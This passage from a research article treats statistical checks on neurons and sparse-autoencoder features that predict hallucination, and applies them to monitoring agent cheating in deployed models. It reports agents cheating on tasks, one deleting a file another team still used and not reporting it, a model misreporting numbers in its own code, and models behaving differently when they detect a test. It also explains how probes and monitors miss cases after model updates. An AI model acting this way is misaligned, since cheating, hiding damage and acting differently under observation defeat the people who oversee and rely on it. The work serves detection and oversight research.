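In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues re-examined the result with five diagnostics: correlation with unselected neurons, stability, agreement between two penalties, intervention, and overlap across datasets and models. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Detection held up. In Gemma, four to nine neurons gave held-out AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, a set of general questions from the web.

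To measure stability, they resampled the responses with replacement five times and repeated the selection on each bootstrap sample. The average Jaccard overlap between the resulting lists was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. This corresponds to two lists sharing roughly six of ten neurons for TriviaQA, six or seven of eight for BioASQ, and two or three of four for NQ-Open. All three overlaps are below 0.7, the level Cavus and colleagues suggest for a stable list, though they describe it as a guideline without a theoretical basis.

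Bootstrap stability is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples, because features that match the behaviour by chance in one resample tend to match it in others. With 16,384 independent noise features, two bootstrap lists of the top 20 would share about one feature on average, around 40 times as many as two random lists. Overlaps of 0.45 to 0.69 are far above that level. But neurons are not independent, so the right benchmark is the overlap when the same bootstrap is run on shuffled labels.

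In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B for academic references and looked for neurons that predict errors in each field of a reference, such as the title or the authors. They fitted an elastic net to 20 random halves of the data and kept a neuron if more than 60% of the fits selected it and its weight was positive. For each field, this left between 30 and 224 of the 1,769,472 neurons. When they repeated the entire procedure with shuffled labels, no neuron reached the 60% threshold.

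They also cite a theoretical bound. If a typical fit selects *q* of *p* neurons and the threshold is π, the expected number of false selections is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

The bound here is below one as long as *q* is below about 595. But the theorem assumes that all irrelevant neurons are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful when some are much more active than others. The shuffled labels are therefore better evidence.

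Other measures of stability can be misleading. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, refitted each classifier with five random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.467. They conclude that this confirms a genuine signal, but changing only the seed cannot rule out sampling noise, as with NeST. *RACE* (2026) compares neuron rankings from subsets of 378 programming problems with the ranking from the full set. For the top 1% of feedforward neurons, the overlap was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.82 with 100 and 0.92 with 300. Because the full set contains every subset, the overlap must approach 1 as the subset grows, even if the scores are noise.

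A selection method can appear perfectly stable because it selects nothing. Blicharz and Grunwald repeated their L1 selection 15 times at different penalties and sample sizes. Some combinations of a strong penalty and a small sample selected no neurons, which gave an overlap of 1. At the penalty they adopted, agreement rose with every increase in sample size, with the largest rise between 1,000 and 3,500 texts.

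### Other sets that work as well

Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected from the three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. They also refitted the classifier with a squared penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, and selected the same number of top-ranked neurons. Only one of the ten TriviaQA neurons, two of the eight BioASQ neurons and none of the four NQ-Open neurons were on both lists. One would expect this if the L1 penalty had picked a few representatives from groups of similar neurons.

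A correlation of 0.7 means that one neuron accounts for only about half of the other's variance, so it may be a poor substitute. Part of the correlation may come from the measure, because dividing every contribution by the same layer total makes them rise and fall together. A more direct test is to delete the selected neurons from the table and repeat the selection. If the second list predicts equally well, the first was not unique.

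In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) predicted wrong answers to medical questions from the activity of one layer at the last token of the prompt, in each of four models. They ranked neurons by individual AUROC and compared the top *k* with random sets of *k*. The ranking helped mainly below about 50 neurons, and by 300 the two kinds of set performed alike. In BioMistral 7B, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best selected set and 0.769 for the whole layer. In each of the other three models, the selected neurons and the random 500 also differed by less than 0.01. A selected list of a few hundred neurons is therefore one of many sets that would predict wrong answers about equally well.

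### The hypergeometric overlap test

Neurons that predict hallucination on several datasets are more likely to reflect something general. The TriviaQA list of ten neurons and the BioASQ list of eight had four in common. Cavus and colleagues tested this overlap with the hypergeometric distribution. If both lists were drawn at random from all 348,160 neurons, the probability of sharing four would be 2.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup>.

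This null is far too easy to reject, because no selection method draws uniformly from the whole network. An L1 penalty applied to raw contributions favours neurons whose contributions vary widely, since these need only small weights. Two runs with meaningless labels would therefore both tend to choose from the same favoured pool. The p-value depends heavily on the size of this pool:

| Neurons that the method could realistically choose | Chance of sharing at least four |
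|---|---|
| 348,160 | 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 100 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.04 |

The formula also treats the four matches as separate coincidences, but if the four neurons are correlated, a single coincidence may produce all four matches. Correlation can also hide a shared signal, because the penalty may select different neurons from the same correlated group on each dataset. The neurons selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap, yet a classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ.

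A better null distribution would come from shuffling the labels within each dataset, repeating both selections and counting the shared neurons. This preserves the correlations among neurons and the method's tendency to select some neurons more than others. We could also count a match when the two lists contain different neurons from the same correlated group, since one may substitute for the other. Four shared neurons out of ten may well be more than this null would produce, but we can't tell from the published p-value.

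### What happened when researchers changed the neurons

Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero or doubled them, and compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five seeds with 500 questions each.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6 | 48.6 |
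| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| Random neurons | 48.2 | 50.4 |

Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 points in MedGemma. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the effects go beyond those of random neurons. But they tested whether the changes differed from zero, not whether they differed from the effects of random neurons. Setting random neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in Gemma and raised it by 1.8 points in MedGemma, where the change was twice as large as the one from the selected neurons.

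The direction of the effect is also odd, since switching off neurons that cause hallucination should raise accuracy. This is possibly because Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with weights of either sign, so some of the neurons may be more active during correct answers.

Vaddi and Vaddi scaled H-neurons in three models on 200 questions from each of six subjects and found practically no effect. Setting the neurons to zero changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points and tripling them changed it by 0.06, but neither change was significant. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to correct medical answers by changing the selected neurons or by steering along directions that separate right from wrong answers. They found no reliable improvement across 16 combinations of model and dataset, even though their detectors worked well.

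The citation study gives the most support for a causal role. Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. For the other three fields, switching off the matching neurons raised accuracy by only 0.6 points for DOIs (the codes that identify papers) and lowered it by 2.0 points for years and 6.1 for venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a six-point gain is about six references.

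Chen and colleagues regard amplification as their clearest evidence, because quadrupling each set of neurons lowered accuracy on its own field. However, quadrupling the title neurons reduced correct titles to 4.7% and correct author lists to zero, which looks like general damage. Their random control only switched neurons off, so we don't know what quadrupling random neurons would do. Even switching off random neurons cut correct titles to 59.9%, so a large change in behaviour doesn't show that the selected neurons are specific to it.

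### Real correlations with the wrong thing

A component can also pass every noise test because it tracks a confounder, something else that affects the behaviour score. Suppose we ask a model 1,000 questions in one format and 1,000 in another, and it gets 30% wrong in the first and 50% wrong in the second. A feature that is active only in the second format, and always active there, has a correlation of 0.20 with errors. With 2,000 responses, the best of 16,384 noise features seldom exceeds 0.10, so the feature easily passes a permutation test. Yet it is constant within each format, so it contains no information about which answers within a format are wrong.

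An unrestricted shuffle cannot reveal this, but shuffling the labels separately within each format would. Similarly, shuffling within each prompt reveals a component that only tracks the topic. Restricted shuffles work only for confounders that the researcher has thought of and recorded.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, built a screen for several confounders in multiple-choice tests. They used SAE features from Gemma 3 1B and 4B and questions from eight datasets. Each question appeared in three formats and four orders of the answer options. They then scored every feature on four kinds of dependence:

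- the letter of the correct option
- the prompt format
- the order of the options
- the topic, length or wording of the text

They converted each score to a percentile and dropped any feature above the 80th percentile on at least one score. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this screen and met further requirements, such as making useful predictions on at least two datasets.

Because percentiles are relative, the screen would reject many features even if none had a serious problem. If the four scores were independent, 59% would fail. Of the 711 features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting hallucinations, 95.5% failed in every setting that used them. The 711 features predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.775, but random features reached 0.761, so the selection added little.

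Nourbakhsh and colleagues narrowed their candidate features to 55, changed them one at a time, and measured the effect on the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its highest score for a wrong one. The table combines the results of changing features over the question and over the answer options.

| | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 41,280 | 28,545 |
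| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 35 | 8 |
| Correct answers made wrong | 36 | 13 |

The selected features moved the margin more than random ones did (95% interval for the difference, 0.014 to 0.067). They also corrected a larger share of wrong answers, but made an equal number of right answers wrong. At the last token of the prompt, random features moved the margin more, by an average of 0.237 compared with 0.154 for selected ones. The direction of a feature's effect often changed with the format or the order of the options, and was no more consistent for selected features than for random ones.

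The features influence which answer the model prefers, but they are not a mechanism for errors. The screen also leaves some confounding. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that 26 of the 55 features still showed signs of tracking format or subject matter.

Hallucination detectors may have similar problems. In Cavus and colleagues' transfer test, the BioASQ classifier had an AUROC of 0.969 on BioASQ but only 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open. It may have learned something particular to BioASQ, such as a type of question that the model usually gets wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi found an average AUROC of 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects, and one detector trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions. They attribute the failures to separate hallucination mechanisms. But in several of their tasks the model chooses between fixed categories, and if the model's errors fall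 mostly in one category, a classifier can learn to detect that category instead of the errors.

### Correlation, intervention and redundant pathways

Some researchers use correlation to make a shortlist and treat intervention as the real test. Gao and colleagues describe their work this way, and CorrSteer also selects features by correlation and then tests them by steering. On this view, careful calibration matters little, because an unrelated component on the shortlist wastes one experiment, while a strict threshold could remove a component with a weak correlation and a large effect.

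This argument assumes that interventions reliably identify the unrelated components. If we run independent tests on 20 components that have no effect, each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. Changing random neurons can also alter behaviour, as the MedGemma and citation results show, so an intervention needs its own null. A researcher who only wants a detector may never intervene, and then calibration and new data are the only safeguards.

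*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises a deeper objection, which is that several incompatible answers can pass the same causal test. Its example is a tiny system with an input *X* that is 0 or 1. Two components copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is:

$$A=X,\qquad B=X,\qquad Y=A\ \text{or}\ B.$$

If we set either *A* or *B* to zero, the other still carries the signal and the output does not change. A researcher who tests one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the two together.

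A common alternative is to keep a candidate set, switch off everything else, and check whether the output is preserved. Keeping *A* alone, *B* alone, or both preserves it. Preferring the smallest set rules out keeping both but leaves *A* and *B* tied. No rule that treats them alike can break the tie, so reporting only *A* would be an arbitrary choice.

A different intervention distinguishes between the explanations. When *X* is 0, we set *A* to 1, and the output becomes 1. If only *B* mattered, the output would be 0, so that explanation is wrong. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the explanation that only *A* matters, so the remaining explanation is that both matter.

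We can add a third component, *C*, that also copies *X* but feeds into nothing. All three have a correlation of 1 with the output *Y*, so marginal screening selects them all. This correctly identifies what varies with *Y*, but it does not distinguish *C* from *A* and *B*. Switching off one component at a time does not distinguish them either, because the output stays the same whichever one is off. To show that *C* is irrelevant, we have to set components to 1 when the input is 0, or switch off *A* and *B* together.

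A causal claim therefore requires intervention, but one kind of intervention may not be enough. For a shortlist of 20 components, switching off every pair takes 190 experiments, and every possible subset takes about a million. In this small example, we know which interventions separate the explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding such interventions as an open problem in large networks, where redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts. Until then, it recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well.

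## Applying the method to a deployed model

In a laboratory study, the researcher chooses the prompts and can produce as many examples of the behaviour as needed. In a deployed model, the behaviour may occur in fewer than one run in a hundred, and an imperfect judge has to find those runs. Runs from the same user or on the same task resemble each other, the inputs change over time, and the developer may replace the model within months.

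### How rare the behaviour is

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives base rates for cheating by agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, and did not report it. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also lists 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

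To see what a low base rate does to a correlation, let *b* be the share of runs with the behaviour. Suppose that a component has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and that its mean is *d* higher in the runs with the behaviour. Its variance over all runs is then $1+b(1-b)d^2$, because the gap between the groups adds to the spread. Putting this into the earlier formula for a yes/no score gives

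$$r=\frac{\sqrt{b(1-b)}\;d}{\sqrt{1+b(1-b)\,d^2}}=\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+\dfrac{1}{b(1-b)}}}.$$

The table applies this to a component with *d* = 1.

| Model | Cheating rate | Correlation when *d* = 1 | Runs needed for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.09 | 12,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.19 | 2,400 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.26 | 1,250 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 0.36 | 540 |
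| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.45 | 200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.44 | 160 |

The component is equally informative in every row, but its correlation is five times as high for Grok 4.7 as for GPT-6.2 Astra. Correlations therefore can't be compared between models with different base rates, and *d* is the better number to report.

Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rates in ordinary use may be quite different. Measured rates also depend on the prompt and on how carefully auditors check the runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found a cheating rate of 33.0%, which fell to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Researchers should measure the base rate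 in a pilot on the traffic they plan to study.

### One design worked through

Suppose a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, and we record 100,000 components, one of which has *d* = 1. In 1,000 natural runs, we expect about eight to contain cheating. The highest correlation among 100,000 noise components exceeds 0.16 in one study out of 20, by the same calculation as in the noise table for smaller samples. The real component has a true correlation of only 0.09, so we will almost certainly miss it.

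The same sample also produces false positives. A sparse-autoencoder feature that is active in only one run has a 0.8% chance of that run being one of the eight cheating runs. If it is, the feature's correlation with cheating is 0.35, more than twice the threshold. Among 10,000 such features, we would expect about 80 to pass the threshold this way.

We could instead collect about 12,500 runs, which should contain 100 cases of cheating, and compare them with 100 honest runs. The threshold for 200 runs is 0.35. The component's correlation would be 0.45, so it should pass. A feature that is active in one cheating run and nowhere else would have a correlation of 0.07.

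To calculate the chance of success for other designs, we can use Fisher's *z*, which stretches the correlation scale so that the sampling error is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$:

$$z(r)=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n-3}\,\bigl[z(r)-z(c)\bigr]\right).$$

Here *r* is the true correlation, *c* is the threshold, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For the balanced design, *z*(0.45) is about 0.48 and *z*(0.35) is about 0.36. Their difference times $\sqrt{197}$ is about 1.7, which gives a power of about 95%. The formula is approximate for a yes/no label and unreliable for features that are rarely active.

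| Runs in the analysis | Cheating runs | 5% threshold | Correlation when *d* = 1 | Chance of finding it | Smallest *d* found 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 natural runs | 8 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1% | 2.3 |
| 100 cheating, 100 honest | 100 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 95% | 0.93 |
| 100 cheating, 400 honest | 100 | 0.22 | 0.37 | over 99% | 0.72 |
| All 12,500 natural runs | 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 | over 99% | 0.63 |

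The last row shows that the gain comes from having 100 cases of cheating, and that balancing the sample adds nothing. The precision of a difference between two averages depends on $n_1n_0/(n_1+n_0)$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups. With 100 cheating runs, this quantity is 50 with 100 honest runs, 80 with 400 and 99 with 12,400. Discarding honest runs therefore loses information, but it saves the work of recording their activity and protects against the false leads from rare features. Four honest runs for each cheating run is a reasonable compromise.

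Solving for the sample size gives

$$n\approx3+\left(\frac{z_p+z_{\text{power}}}{z(r)}\right)^2.$$

For 100,000 components and a 5% family-wise error rate, $z_p$ is about 5.02, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of success. At a base rate of 0.8%, the component with *d* = 1 needs about 5,000 natural runs, which would include about 40 cases of cheating. A balanced sample needs only 175 responses, but half of them must be cases of cheating, and finding those takes about 11,000 runs.

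All these figures assume independent runs. If the 100 cases come from ten users or ten tasks, the real noise level is higher, and the permutation test has to move each user's or task's runs as a block.

### Errors by the judge

Let *s* be the share of real cases that the judge catches and *f* the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share $b'=sb+f(1-b)$ of all runs. If its errors have nothing to do with the component once we know the true label, the correlation with the judge's labels is

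$$r'=r\,(s-f)\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{b'(1-b')}}.$$

A judge's errors reduce the correlation by a larger fraction when cheating is rare. At a base rate of 0.8%, a judge that catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag about 214 of 12,500 runs, only 90 of them correctly. The correlation over all the runs then falls from 0.09 to 0.05. If half the runs were cheating, the same judge would lower the correlation only from 0.45 to 0.40.

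The balanced design is affected more. In a sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs, only about 42 of the flagged runs actually show the behaviour. This lowers the correlation to about 0.19, far below the threshold of 0.35, and the chance of finding the component drops from 95% to about 1%.

Even a very low rate of labelling errors can matter when the behaviour is rare. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Telling FIBS* that 0.74% of the labels in their training set for detecting false statements are wrong. That rate is harmless in their case because half of the examples are positive. If a judge mislabelled runs at the same rate when only 0.8% were cheating, nearly half of the runs it flagged would be honest.

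The remedy is to check every flagged run by hand, which in this example means reading 214 runs instead of 12,500. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed each case of successful cheating its transcript tool found. Cheating that the judge misses barely affects the honest group, where it makes up less than 0.1% of runs. But if the judge misses mainly subtle cases, the selected components will track only blatant cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore tested its automatic monitor on cheating that people had identified, to estimate how much the monitor misses. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

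Human reviewers can be wrong too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first took several flagged runs for grader mistakes, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code.

### Negatives from the same tasks

An average cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come entirely from one scenario in which the model cheats 20% of the time. Suppose it does, and that a component is active throughout that scenario and nowhere else, perhaps because it responds to the programming language used there. Over all runs, the component's correlation with cheating is 0.44. If we balance the sample by comparing the 100 cheating runs with 100 honest runs drawn from all scenarios, the correlation rises to 0.97, because only about three of the honest runs come from that scenario. The component then looks like a nearly perfect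 detector of cheating, although it only tracks which scenario is running.

If we draw the honest runs from the same scenario as the cheating runs, the component is constant and drops out. With 12,500 runs spread evenly over 25 scenarios, that scenario has 100 cheating and 400 honest runs, which is the third design in the table above. If the cheating is spread over several scenarios, we can match each cheating run with up to four honest runs of the same task that have the same system prompt and a similar length.

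Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, used matched negatives to test probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Three of the four test sets for harmful replies contain each prompt twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one. A probe that detects only the topic does no better than guessing on these pairs.

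The timing of the recording also matters, because activity recorded after the agent has cheated may reflect the text of the cheating itself, which a text monitor could detect more easily. Hollinsworth and colleagues mark the first step at which an agent pursues a hidden task, and count all earlier steps of the same run as negatives. Positives and negatives from the same run share a task, but the negatives come earlier, so a component that tracks transcript length would look relevant. Their negatives also include every step of honest runs, which reduces the problem.

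### Balanced samples and the alarm rate in use

A researcher might use the selected component as an alarm. With *d* = 1 and normally distributed activity, a threshold that 1% of honest runs exceed will flag about 9% of cheating runs. In a balanced test set, 90% of the alarms are correct. Cheating is much rarer in natural runs, so 12,500 of them produce about nine correct alarms and 124 false ones, and only 7% of the alarms are correct.

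A classifier trained on the balanced sample has the same problem with its probabilities. If its negatives are a random sample of honest runs, we can correct the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability:

$$\text{log-odds in use}=\text{log-odds in the balanced sample}+\log\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

At a base rate of 0.8%, the correction to the log-odds is −4.8, which turns a predicted probability of 90% into 7%. The correction doesn't apply to matched negatives, because they are not a random sample of honest runs. In that case, the alarm threshold has to come from a separate sample of ordinary traffic.

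Xueping Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculated how large that sample must be. If we set the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent honest tasks, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. Repeated runs of the same task count as one task. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, *m* must be at least 59, and for a rate of at most 1%, at least 299.

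The false-alarm rate per run may also be the wrong quantity. If the rate is 5% at each opportunity and a task has ten independent opportunities, a task in which the model behaves honestly will set off at least one alarm 40.1% of the time.

In Gao's main experiment, probes predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over single runs. But with ten attempts at each task and a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of tasks, it flagged none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks, probably because those tasks differed from the ones used to set the threshold. The test was small, but such differences are normal in deployment.

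A low share of correct alarms is tolerable if a second check takes little work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) passes prompts the probe is uncertain about to a language model. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone. In the example above, a second judge would read only about 133 of the 12,500 runs.

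### From staged examples to natural traffic

Because real cases are scarce, many researchers write or provoke them. *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception by agents, had too few real examples of concealment and equivocation, so it added dialogues written by another model. It also generated honest counterparts. Without these counterparts, a component that distinguishes generated text from real text would have correlated with deception.

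Hollinsworth and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that staged examples can be enough. They trained probes on about 153,000 largely artificial transcripts and tested them on long agent runs. The best AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, slightly better than the strongest language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions. However, the sabotage in these runs was also staged, because the agents had been told to pursue a hidden task. On the second set, the researchers also had to ask the agent about a "hidden side task", because a more general question gave false alarms in long runs. A deployed monitor would need a question that works for unknown kinds of sabotage.

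*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained only on artificial conversations improved when the researchers added realistic samples from the datasets that stood in for deployment. Even with 256 of these samples, training on both kinds of data gave better results than training on the realistic samples alone.

How far examples transfer also depends on the behaviour. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on the others.

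| What the probe detects | AUROC on generated conversations | AUROC on real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Transfer looked better on generated data for all three behaviours. For instruction following, a probe trained on one kind of real conversation was only slightly better than guessing on the others. Transfer between kinds of cheating may also be poor, since searching for a published answer and tampering with a scorer are different actions. Researchers should therefore stage every kind of cheating they want to detect, and test components on kinds not used to select them.

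Recent models may also behave differently in a staged test. In a quick experiment that peralice calls "very tentative", the model was told in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. If some staged runs look more like tests than others, a component that tracks whether a run looks like a test will correlate negatively with cheating in those runs, but may not in ordinary use.

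Removing the runs in which the model mentions a test would not fully solve this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without mentioning it, found by translating activations into text.

### When the model is replaced

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, and Anthropic released the next version of the model on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A three-month study may therefore describe a model that has already been replaced.

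In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models and tested the same probes after various updates to the models. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left 13.75% of the probes with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least fragile. In a smaller check, retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy, so the information had usually survived in a different direction.

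A probe can raise many more false alarms after a model update even when its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept both the probe and its threshold fixed, with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. In their worst case, the update raised the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if all scores rise by the same amount, but more of them pass the threshold. For normally distributed scores, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

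Missing a harmful prompt is more dangerous than raising a false alarm because nobody complains about a missing alarm. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Shire and Kim could restore the false-alarm rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold.

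Some transfer methods are less sensitive to updates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) transfers probes from one model to another by describing each input through its similarity to a set of reference texts. In one test, the AUROC of the transferred probes changed by only about one percentage point after fine-tuning.

These studies used whole activation vectors, so they are only indirect evidence about short lists of components. A short list is probably more fragile, since it has fewer other signals to compensate if one fails. Fine-tuning leaves each neuron in place, so we can at least retest the same neurons. A model trained from scratch has no matching neurons, and we would need to train a new sparse autoencoder to get its features.

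After fine-tuning, retesting an old list of components takes less data than searching again. With 20 fixed components, $z_p$ falls from 5.02 to 3.02, so the balanced sample for *d* = 1 needs about 83 responses instead of 175. At a base rate of 0.8%, collecting them takes about 5,200 runs instead of 11,000. If the old components fail the retest, a new search is necessary.

### Features in system cards

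Some developers report internal features in system cards, which describe how a model was tested before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. According to the summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, features related to evaluations became more active during training, and suppressing them sometimes increased misaligned responses. This suggests that these features influence behaviour, provided that suppressing random features of similar activity and strength has a smaller effect.

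For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features for reward hacking and deception to search training transcripts. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card, the system flagged transcripts with activations at the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour. If the percentile refers to similar transcripts, each feature flags about 1% of them, whatever it responds to, and 20 independent features would together flag about 18%. Another summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

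Such cases are useful leads, but they don't show how well a feature tracks the behaviour. To test this directly, researchers could flag an equal number of transcripts using random features that are active about as often, mix them with the transcripts flagged by the selected feature, and have reviewers count the worrying cases without knowing which set each transcript came from.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a different measure, from the card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored out of 10 whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises the card for saying little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The scores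 should also be compared with a null, because a judge may find a plausible connection between almost any internal signal and any choice. One could pair each transcript with the internal readings from another run of the same task and see how often the score still reaches 6.

### What to report

The right-hand column fills in the design with 400 honest runs from the same scenario, using invented but consistent results.

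| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and dates of the runs | One version, runs from a single month |
| Responses (*n*) | Number analysed, and how many tasks and users they cover | 500 runs of one scenario, each by a different user |
| Positives | Number, natural base rate, and how people checked the judge | 100 of 12,500 runs; people read every flagged run and a sample of the others |
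| Candidates (*p*) | Kind of component, number and pooling rule | 100,000 features, mean over the tokens before the first cheating step, with honest runs cut at similar points |
| Filters | Every filter, and whether it used the labels | Dropped features active in fewer than 10 runs, without using the labels |
| Null | What was shuffled, in what blocks, and which steps were repeated | Labels shuffled within the scenario 999 times, with the full selection repeated |
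| Threshold | Its value and the error rate it controls | Correlation of 0.22, family-wise error rate of 5% |
| Held-out result | Detection and false alarms at a fixed threshold on new natural runs | 9 of 100 cheating runs caught, with 124 false alarms in 12,400 honest runs |
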